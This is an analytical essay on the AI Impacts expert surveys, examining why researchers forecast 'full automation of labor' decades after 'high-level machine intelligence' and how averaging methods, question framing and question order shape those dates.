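# The gap between "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" in surveys of AI researchers

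## What were researchers asked, and how far apart were the answers?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who publish on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach various abilities and what the consequences will be. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first three surveys, some respondents estimated when machines will be able to outdo people at every task, which the survey team calls "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Others estimated when machines will be able to outdo people in every occupation, which the team calls "full automation of labor" (FAOL).

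The two events sound nearly the same, but the estimates are decades apart. The combined forecasts from 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The gap was just as striking in 2016 and 2022. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their October 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they cannot explain it.

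### The survey series

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first wave in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences and got 738 responses. In 2023 it added four publication venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and offered each of them $50. It got 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people it reached, and as far as the team knew this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

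There is little sign that the wider pool of respondents in 2023 distorted comparisons with earlier years. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL.

The questions have hardly changed between waves. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methods, explains that the team keeps the wording the same so that it can measure change over time. The team also asks about some topics in several ways to see whether answers depend on wording that should not matter. FAOL began as a check of this kind. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues list it as one of three ways to estimate when HLMI would arrive, along with asking directly and asking about recent progress that could be extrapolated.

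The same post, dated 31 October 2025, describes the results of the 2024 wave as coming soon. AI Impacts has since put a new title at the top of its homepage, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that includes the words "sooner than we thought". The number of respondents matches none of the three earlier waves, so the title probably refers to the 2024 survey. The journal article compares HLMI and FAOL for 2016, 2022 and 2023.

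### The two definitions

HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". Grace and colleagues adapted this task-based definition in 2016 from a question about jobs in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues raised the standard by requiring machines to do every task, and to do it better and more cheaply than people.

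The definition of FAOL has two steps. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The team then restates the definition, referring to an occupation as "the task". For any occupation, it must be possible to build machines that "carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people.

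In 2022 and 2023, both definitions included the same two instructions. Respondents were to ignore any respect in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being eligible for a jury. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption", which meant estimating when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them for it. A law reserving surgery for human surgeons would therefore delay neither high-level machine intelligence nor full automation of labor, as defined. The two sets of questions had different lead-ins and differed in one background assumption, but their instructions on what to count as success were the same.

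The survey team randomly assigned each respondent to estimate a date for either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts' summary page for the project, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal article, explains that the groups are unequal because the team sent some questions to more people, depending partly on how important it thought each question was.

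Respondents were assigned their question at random, so the gap can't be explained by different kinds of people answering each one. If they had chosen for themselves, people excited about AI might have picked "machine intelligence" and people worried about jobs "labor". Random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of enthusiasts and skeptics. Selective skipping could undo that, but few people skipped. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped question, about automating the job of AI researcher, was answered by 90%. The gap must come from the questions or from how respondents answered them.

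### How respondents gave their dates

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the probability that it would have happened within a stated number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For HLMI the last figure is 40 because of a mistake in an earlier wave, which the team kept for consistency. Half the respondents got each format, and they kept it for the whole survey.

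The team turns each person's three points into a smooth curve of probability over time and averages the curves into an aggregate forecast. The 50% date is the year that forecast reaches 50%.

The format of the question makes a large difference to the answers, even though both formats can express the same forecast. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years can write "20 years" next to 50% in the fixed-probabilities format, or "50%" next to 20 years in the fixed-years format. Yet in 2023 the people who answered fixed-probabilities questions put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and the people who answered fixed-years questions put it 34 years away. This is a framing effect, a change in answers about the same event that comes from wording or presentation. Grace and colleagues write in the preprint that they do not know which format is more accurate, so they give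 the two equal weight.

Both question formats went to both groups, so the format effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Changing the format doubled the expected wait for HLMI, while asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the wait, from 24 years to 93.

### The published dates

The figures for all three waves appear in the journal article by Grace and colleagues; the gaps follow by subtraction.

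| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 50% date, HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date, FAOL | 2136 or 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| **HLMI–FAOL gap (years)** | **75 or 77** | **104** | **69** |
| 10% date, HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% date, FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap between the 10% dates (years) | 11 | 21 | 10 |

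The FAOL date from the 2016 survey is reported as both 2136 and 2138. In the body of their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues give a wait of 122 years, which leads to 2138, but their abstract gives 120 years, which leads to 2136. The journal article has 2136 in its text and 2138 in its table of dates. The two-year difference doesn't matter. For the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, the team first reported 2059, but small changes to its code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

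Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 or 28 years later. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. The FAOL shift was almost four times as large in years, but the two shifts were about equal as a share of the remaining wait. The wait fell by a little over a third in each case, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL.

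The two groups disagreed by roughly the same factor about the 10% dates as about the 50% dates. In 2023, the HLMI group put a 10% chance 4 years away and the FAOL group put it 14 years away, a ratio of about three and a half, compared with nearly four for the 50% dates. Because the ratios are similar, the gap in years is larger for later dates, and the gap of only ten years at 10% doesn't mean the groups agreed about the near future.

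The peak gap of 104 years in 2022 is based on 202 answers about FAOL, and the 2016 figure on 97. Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, using a method that discounts extreme answers. They found that the HLMI date moved by about 12 years, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17, and the FAOL date by about 38 years, with an interval from 13 to 62. The FAOL date is the less reliable of the two, so the gap's widening to 104 years and then shrinking to 69 is weak evidence of a real change. The existence of a large gap is much better supported, since it appeared in three surveys and the 2023 survey had hundreds of respondents for each milestone.

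The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appeared in different parts of the world. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74, a difference that got a good deal of attention in the 2017 paper. For FAOL, the two groups' forecasts were 104 and 169 years. The gap between HLMI and FAOL was therefore 74 years for the Asian group and 95 for the North American group, both larger than the 44-year difference between the two regions' HLMI forecasts.

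In the extrapolation questions, 2023 respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance during the time they had worked in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is loose, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, and because the straight line ignores the acceleration that most respondents reported. Still, of the three approaches that the team designed in 2016, only the occupation question gave a much longer estimate.

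### Why the order is surprising

A gap of 69 years would be strange in either direction. What makes this one stranger is that FAOL comes second.

An occupation such as nursing can be seen as a single complex task or as a bundle of tasks, such as drawing blood, keeping records, calming a frightened patient, and deciding which patient to see next. If HLMI has arrived, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They can therefore do nursing on either view, because fitting the parts of the bundle together is also a task. The same is true of every other occupation, so all occupations are fully automatable, which is FAOL. On this argument, HLMI implies FAOL, so FAOL cannot arrive later than HLMI.

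Full automation of labor (FAOL) might well arrive before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). People do many things that aren't part of any occupation, and machines could become able to do every job while still being unable to do some of those things. If anything, the wording of the definitions also suggests that FAOL would come first, because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built", whereas HLMI requires that machines can do the tasks.

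The implication carries over to probabilities. Write *H* for the year in which HLMI arrives and *F* for the year in which FAOL arrives. If *F* is never later than *H*, then for any year *t*

P(*F* ≤ *t*) ≥ P(*H* ≤ *t*).

The chance of FAOL by a given year must be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. In the 2023 survey, the forecast chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, so the chance of FAOL by then should have been at least 50%. Instead, it passed 10% only in 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116.

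The step from tasks to occupations is open to dispute, because a job may be more than the tasks that make it up. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relation between the two debatable, and in the journal article they claim only that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to put it close. Some looseness in the concepts could justify a small gap between the dates. But for the 2023 dates to be consistent, machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than any worker, yet need another 69 years before they could do every job.

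Each 2023 respondent dated either HLMI or FAOL, not both, so no individual is on record as predicting HLMI before FAOL. But suppose every researcher in the pool would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year. Averaging preserves that order, and random assignment made each group a fair sample of the same pool, so the FAOL forecast would have been no later than the HLMI forecast, apart from sampling error. It was 69 years later, so many respondents must have been disposed to give a later date for occupations than they would have given for tasks.

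This is a less serious failing than holding two contradictory beliefs at once. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive, so many of the rest may have come up with an estimate on the spot, based on whatever the question brought to mind. Someone asked to estimate dates for both events together might have noticed the conflict and changed one of the answers, but we can't tell from the survey which one.

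## How large is the gap in the raw answers, and can the two dates be combined?

Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, from which the survey team calculated the dates 2047 and 2116. The gap is already present in the raw answers, but the calculation affects its size, especially at the early and late ends of the forecasts.

### How the team calculated the dates

Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to those three points. A gamma curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers determine how it climbs: one sets its shape and the other stretches it along the time axis. Write *G*(*t*) for the height of the curve after *t* years. The software picks the two numbers that make

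(*p*₁ − *G*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *G*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *G*(*t*₃))²

as small as possible, where the *p*'s are the respondent's probabilities and the *t*'s are the matching years. The aggregate forecast is the average height of all *n* respondents' curves in each year:

*A*(*t*) = (*G*₁(*t*) + *G*₂(*t*) + … + *G*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. When Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that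 pass through all three points, the aggregate forecast barely changed.

### The answers before any processing

Adamczewski also tabulated the raw 2023 answers. These are the medians, with the two question formats kept apart.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
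| **Fixed years** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The gap appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not produce it. When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median answers for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labor (FAOL) were 50 years apart. When respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, those asked about HLMI gave a median 10% chance within 10 years, while those asked about FAOL gave a median 10% chance within 50 years.

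Extreme answers didn't produce it either, since a median ignores how extreme they are. A mean of the years would have been useless here. The team coded "never" as 100 million years, so a handful of such answers is enough to push the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years. (Averaging the heights of the curves avoids this problem, because someone who answers "never" just contributes a probability near zero.)

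The two groups' answers overlapped. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. Some people asked about occupations (FAOL) therefore gave timelines as short as the typical person asked about tasks (HLMI). But at least half of the FAOL group gave 70 years or more, while at least 85% of the HLMI group gave 50 or less.

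The near-term gap is also larger in the raw medians than in the published dates. The published 10% dates are only ten years apart, but the median respondents put a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence 5 years away and a 10% chance of full automation of labor 40 years away. The difference comes from the averaging used for the published dates.

### What averaging does to a divided group

Adamczewski plotted the probabilities from the individual FAOL curves year by year. For 2040 and 2060, most were very low and a few were high. Those few lift the mean well above the median, which is why the aggregate forecast reaches 10% so early. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into a large cluster near 0 and another near 1. By 2500 most are near 1, and a minority of low ones holds the mean down. The HLMI answers are also lopsided, but less so, and never split into two strong clusters.

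Suppose ten people estimate the chance of FAOL by some year, and six say 5% while four say 95%. The mean is 41%, which nobody in the group gave as an estimate, and the median is 5%. If two of the six switch to 95%, the mean rises to 59% and the median jumps to 95%.

In a split group, the mean and the median both pass 50% at about the point where half the people have moved from the low cluster to the high one. This is probably why the choice between them matters little for the 50% dates. Adamczewski's preferred method, which uses the median, gives HLMI and FAOL nearly the same 50% years as the original method did. The 2116 date for FAOL therefore reflects the number of respondents in each cluster more than a shared belief. A large share thought FAOL would almost certainly have happened by around then, and another large share thought it almost certainly wouldn't have, so a typical respondent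 did not give it a 50% chance.

The choice matters a great deal away from 50%. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts the 80% date for FAOL at 2843, because the mean cannot reach 80% until many of the doubters' curves have risen. That date should not be read as a prediction.

Forecasting researchers have long known about this side effect. Taylor and Meng note that averaging probabilities is the most common way to combine experts' forecasts and tends to make the combined forecast more spread out. One alternative is to average the years that people attach to each probability. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, a study of economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, found that this kind of averaging gave narrower and better forecasts. Averaging years doesn't work on the survey data, because a single answer of 100 million years would outweigh all the others.

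Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and the median respondent gave FAOL exactly 0% within ten years. Adamczewski avoided this by capping extreme answers, and found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% were 10% and every one above 90% were 90%. The ordinary mean therefore loses a lot of information about FAOL, because many of the answers were below 10%. There is no agreed rule for which average to use, and the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean.

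### How much of 2116 is extrapolation?

The fixed-years questions about FAOL went no further than 2073, 43 years before 2116. The average answer for 2073 was only 25%, so these respondents would reach 50% at some later date that the questions didn't cover. For HLMI, the average answer was already 55% at 40 years, so the 50% point falls within the range of the questions.

The 50% point lies beyond 2073, but how far beyond depends on the shape of the curve. If someone gave the median answers of 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, a gamma curve through those two points would reach 50% after about 160 years, while a lognormal curve, another standard choice for waiting times, would take about 230. Both curves fit the answers exactly, so we can't choose between them from the answers alone.

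This is less of a problem for the published date than it sounds. The average uses the height of each curve in a given year, and in 2116 the two curves are still close together, at about 26% and 22%. That helps explain why Adamczewski found so little effect from changing the type of curve. The other half of the respondents, who had the fixed-probabilities format, stated their own 50% year, with a median of 70 years, or 2093. The 2116 date combines their answers with what the curves imply about everyone else. I would trust "several decades after HLMI" much more than the exact year.

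### Two other yardsticks

The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI was 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The raw medians were also twice as long with fixed years, at 40 years rather than 20. The survey team found that fixed years produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022 as well.

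The gap between tasks and occupations remains even if we pair the question formats that should shrink it most, using the one that gives later dates for HLMI and the one that gives earlier dates for FAOL. The medians are then 40 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL, a gap of 30 years.

In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment in which people estimated uncertain quantities both ways. Fixing the quantity and asking for its probability, as the fixed-years format does, did slightly but consistently better on accuracy and other measures. This is only a mild reason to lean toward the later HLMI dates, because the advantage was small and forecasting a technology decades ahead is a different kind of problem.

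The other point of comparison is the 19-year estimate from respondents' own rates of progress, which uses neither probabilities nor fitted curves. If someone has worked in an area for 5 years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance to human-level performance in that time, the whole distance would take 25 years at that rate, leaving 20 to go. Grace and colleagues point out that some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods that may never need to reach human level for machines to do everything. They would still be surprised if most people's own fields were on course to reach human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole. If they're right, the projection is evidence for the HLMI dates, though it can't distinguish a wait of 19 years from one of 34.

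### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers into a single forecast. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so merging the answers directly would have given FAOL less than a third of the weight. Adamczewski therefore resampled the FAOL answers so that each question counted equally, then took the median of all the curves.

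| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method and is six years earlier than the published date.)

The combined 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. Mixing two sets of answers can't do that by itself, but Adamczewski also switched from the mean to the median, which gives a narrower forecast when people disagree this much. The combined range, 2048 to 2103, is narrow in good part because of this switch. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the switch is an improvement, and moderate confidence in combining the questions.

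The range also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of the combined curves runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. When Grilo shared the results on a forum in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), one reader objected that at least a quarter of the experts were apparently certain of automation by 2103. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. This has a limited effect on the combined dates, because lowering all those 100% figures to 95% would not change the date when the median reaches 80%.

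Adamczewski argues for combining the questions mainly for practical reasons. People will remember and repeat one number whatever the survey team does, and if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. Another argument is consistency, since the team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers despite the large difference between them. Anyone who objects to merging across wordings should object to that as well. AI Impacts recommended the reanalysis to its readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and, according to Adamczewski, plans to use the new code for later surveys.

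One objection to combining the dates is that an average of answers to two different questions may answer neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, the combined date of 2073 falls halfway between an invention and its spread through the economy, and corresponds to no actual event. That reading conflicts with the survey's instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption, but the objection would apply to any real difference between the two events.

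The consistency argument is weaker than it looks for the same reason. The two formats ask about the same event, so when their answers differ, at least one set must be wrong, and averaging them is reasonable if we don't know which. HLMI and FAOL may or may not be the same event. If they are, equal weighting makes sense only for someone who has no idea which wording misleads people more. If one wording causes most of the error, the combined forecast still gives its answers half the weight.

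Adamczewski acknowledges a more radical worry, that expert opinion may be "undefined or unstable" when it shifts this much with the wording, and replies that scientists often have to combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. That is fair, but it supports only a modest use of the combined forecast, as a description of what researchers would say if a coin toss decided which of the two questions they got. The combined forecast is a better forecast of AI than the separate dates only if the errors in the two sets of answers roughly cancel, which depends on what caused the gap.

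## What could explain the gap?

The survey team has published two lists of possible causes, and the later list is shorter. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested four. Respondents might have expected a major disruption to science, which they were told to rule out only in the HLMI question. Estimating when particular jobs would be automated before answering the FAOL question might have changed their view of FAOL. They might have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they might have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The team based the last two suggestions on its experience testing the questions.

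In the 2025 journal article, Grace and colleagues kept disruption and question order as possible explanations, dropped the other two, and added a general remark that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. The article gives no reason for the cut, so the cut is not evidence against either dropped explanation. The team also became more careful about calling the gap a "framing effect". Both versions discuss the gap under a neutral heading, but a cross-reference in the preprint still uses that phrase, and the journal article omits it there. Both versions say that the gap would be a framing effect insofar as HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

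### A disruption to science

The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question did not. Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse to halt research could therefore give a later date for FAOL without being inconsistent.

The raw medians from 2023 give a rough idea of how likely such a disruption would have to be. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that a disruption would prevent it altogether. If *d* is the chance of a disruption, then

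P(FAOL) = (1 − *d*) × P(HLMI, assuming no disruption).

The median answers were 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50, so *d* would have to be about 80%. This is only an illustration, because medians from two groups don't strictly combine this way. The average answers give a lower but still very high figure of about 55%.

The explanation looks worse for shorter periods, because it would require a disruption to be more likely within 10 years than within 50, which can't be true. For 20 years, the median probabilities were 30% for high-level machine intelligence and 2% for full automation of labor, which would require a 93% chance of disruption. For 10 years, the medians were 10% and 0%, which would require certainty.

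The same respondents' answers about retail work support the same conclusion. Everyone in the FAOL group also estimated when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson, again with no instruction to rule out a disruption. Adamczewski found that the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. People who thought that science would probably collapse would hardly have been so confident, unless they expected the collapse to come after machines could do retail work but before they could do all other jobs.

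Respondents also didn't seem to expect a catastrophe from AI itself. When the team asked in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14%, according to AI Impacts. A lesser disaster could still set back research, but respondents in the FAOL group would have had to think of that possibility themselves. The missing condition may explain a few years of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

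### The questions that came first

Respondents in the FAOL group answered questions about particular occupations before the question about FAOL. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they first read what makes an occupation fully automatable and gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that. Finally, they read the definition of FAOL and estimated when it would arrive. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the same sequence, and the journal article describes it for 2023.

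In 2022, the HLMI group was asked for its forecast in part 1 of 7, directly after reading the definition. The questions about milestone tasks, such as folding laundry, came in part 5. This rules out one possible order effect for that year, that people gave early dates for HLMI because they had just been thinking about fairly easy tasks. The gap was largest in 2022, so it doesn't depend on this effect. The order may have been different in 2023, when, according to AI Impacts, the team made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions".

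The earlier questions may have pushed FAOL later through anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. Only the questions about the AI researcher and the respondent's own choice of last occupation could have provided anchors for a date in the next century. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2016 forecasts for the other three occupations were 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for working as a surgeon, all earlier than the HLMI date of 2061. Anchoring on those dates would have made the FAOL forecast earlier and narrowed the gap.

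A better explanation is that the sequence made people look for the hardest case. FAOL arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable, so its date is the latest of all the dates for individual occupations. For every occupation *i*, with *Tᵢ* as the year when machines can do it,

P(FAOL by year *t*) ≤ P(*Tᵢ* ≤ *t*).

If ten occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by some year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is only 35%. In reality the same advances would help automate many jobs, so the true figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 90%. People are probably more likely to take this limit into account if they have just named an occupation that is hard to automate than if they think about "every task" at once.

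Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, describes a similar effect. People tend to judge an outcome more likely when its description is "unpacked" into specific cases. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes". The FAOL sequence unpacks the possibility that full automation doesn't happen. A single occupation that machines can't do is enough to prevent it, and respondents had just named a candidate. The HLMI group never had to name the task that would be hardest for machines.

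The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fit this account. Grace and colleagues also applied their FAOL test to each occupation, again using the fixed-probabilities answers.

| 50% date | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
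| Respondent's choice of last occupation | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

FAOL moved by about as much as the last occupation and far more than truck driving or shop work. The intervals are wide, and distant dates tend to move by more years than near ones, so the table doesn't prove that respondents derived one answer from the other. But it suggests that they already had a very distant date in mind before they reached the FAOL question. If so, the gap comes mostly from how they thought about the hardest jobs and less from the phrase "full automation of labor".

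It is still unclear whether the earlier questions created the pessimism or only revealed it. A respondent who already believed that some jobs would take a century to automate would have given the same FAOL date without the earlier questions.

### Different ideas of a task

The survey team meant "task" to cover anything a worker does, however complicated, but respondents may have had something smaller in mind. For example, they may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, and so expected FAOL to come only once robots had hands as good as ours.

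The dates for individual milestones don't support this version. In 2023, the physical task with the latest date was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which Grace and colleagues put at 17 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. Folding laundry and assembling LEGO were forecast to be less than ten years away. Truck driving and retail sales, which both involve physical work, were also forecast to come before HLMI.

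In the 2016 survey, forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher, which is mostly mental, ranged from 80 to 124 years depending on the respondents' region, compared with 45 years for HLMI in the whole sample. In 2023, respondents still expected the job to be automated after HLMI, and even after surgeon, which needs far more dexterity. Apart from the occupation that respondents themselves chose as the last, only FAOL had a later forecast than AI researcher in that survey.

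Respondents' choices of last occupation follow the same pattern. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard job categories. The most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. The trades didn't make the top five. (Respondents had dated "AI researcher" moments earlier, which may have put computing jobs in their minds. It is also their own line of work, and people may see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of others.)

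The other version of the idea is more promising. People may read "task" as something short and well specified, with a clear end, while a job also involves deciding what needs doing, handling surprises and taking responsibility over months or years. On this view, a machine could outperform people at every task on a list and still be unable to do a whole job.

AI research allows a fairly direct comparison. Respondents in 2023 thought it would take 19 years until AI could take a one-sentence research question, conduct a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than all 39 milestone tasks, including solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, which they forecast would take 27 years. Part of that difference is legitimate, since the job involves more than writing one paper. The milestone tasks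 also had an easier standard, because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whatever the cost.

But that explanation can't account for an early HLMI forecast, since "every task" includes every task in AI research. Yet HLMI was forecast three years earlier than the mathematics problem. Different people answered the two questions, and the mathematics problem might be beyond human workers too, in which case HLMI wouldn't require it. Still, we would expect the earlier HLMI forecast if people in the HLMI group had ordinary, manageable tasks in mind and did not search for the hardest one.

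The idea that respondents firmly believed jobs would take decades longer than tasks is hard to reconcile with answers to another question. In each survey, some respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would then become *vastly* better than people at all professions. In 2023, the median answer was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. The thirty-year figure was also 60% in 2022, up from 50% in 2016.

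Being vastly better at all professions is more demanding than FAOL in most respects. If the median respondent thought machines would probably reach that level within thirty years of HLMI, a 69-year delay before FAOL makes little sense. The word "professions" may have made some people think of doctors and lawyers rather than plumbers, so the answers are weaker evidence against the physical version of the idea. But respondents also gave a median 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of HLMI, which would leave little time for robotics to lag behind.

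A looser explanation is still consistent with this evidence. The word "task" may have brought easier examples to mind for respondents who had no settled theory of how tasks differ from jobs, and the difference may have faded once a question put HLMI and professions side by side.

### Adoption in place of feasibility

Respondents may also have estimated when machines would actually replace workers. The wording made this reading somewhat more likely. The 2022 questionnaire asked about the probability of HLMI "existing", but the fixed-years version of the FAOL question asked how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen". The phrase "full automation of labor" also sounds like a change in the economy. Laws, unions, customers' habits and the cost of replacing equipment could delay such a change long after the technology was ready.

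However, the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, was easy to find. AI Impacts put it at the start of the occupation questions and repeated it when asking for the last occupation, just before FAOL. Even respondents who skimmed the instructions would have had to miss it twice or forget it almost immediately.

The order of the occupations fits this explanation less well. Surgery is a licensed profession in which mistakes can kill, so hospitals and patients would probably be slow to hand it over to machines. AI research has few such barriers. A lab could immediately start using software that did research better and more cheaply than its staff. If respondents had been thinking about adoption, they should have put surgeon later than AI researcher, but they put it earlier. They also put truck driving only about 12 years away, which would be fast for replacing a whole workforce and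 its vehicles.

Respondents could have estimated when automation would be feasible for the individual occupations, but when it would be adopted once they saw "full automation of labor". If so, their FAOL dates should be much later than their dates for the last occupation. The two dates shifted similarly between 2022 and 2023, which is a slight reason to doubt this explanation, but comparing the dates themselves would be far more informative.

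### Reluctance to accept full automation

Some respondents may also have given distant dates because they didn't want to accept what FAOL implies. If machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, they can do the jobs of chief executives, generals and ministers. Competition would then push organisations to hand over those jobs, since a firm with a human at the top would make decisions more slowly than its rivals. Anyone who thinks of AI as a tool that people will always control may find this hard to imagine, and may give a date so distant that it amounts to "never".

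HLMI has the same implication, because running a company or a country is made up of tasks, but "every task" is more abstract than a list of jobs. The suggestion would also help explain why the FAOL group was so sharply split about late this century. That split is weak evidence, however, because it could just as easily arise if some people in the group thought about feasibility and others about adoption.

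Two other results count against reluctance as a main cause. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These respondents were not, on the whole, avoiding unpleasant thoughts about AI. Management also came only fourth among the occupations named as the last to be automated, with about half as many answers as computer and mathematical work. It should have come first if the main obstacle were reluctance to imagine humans losing control.

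### How to tell the causes apart

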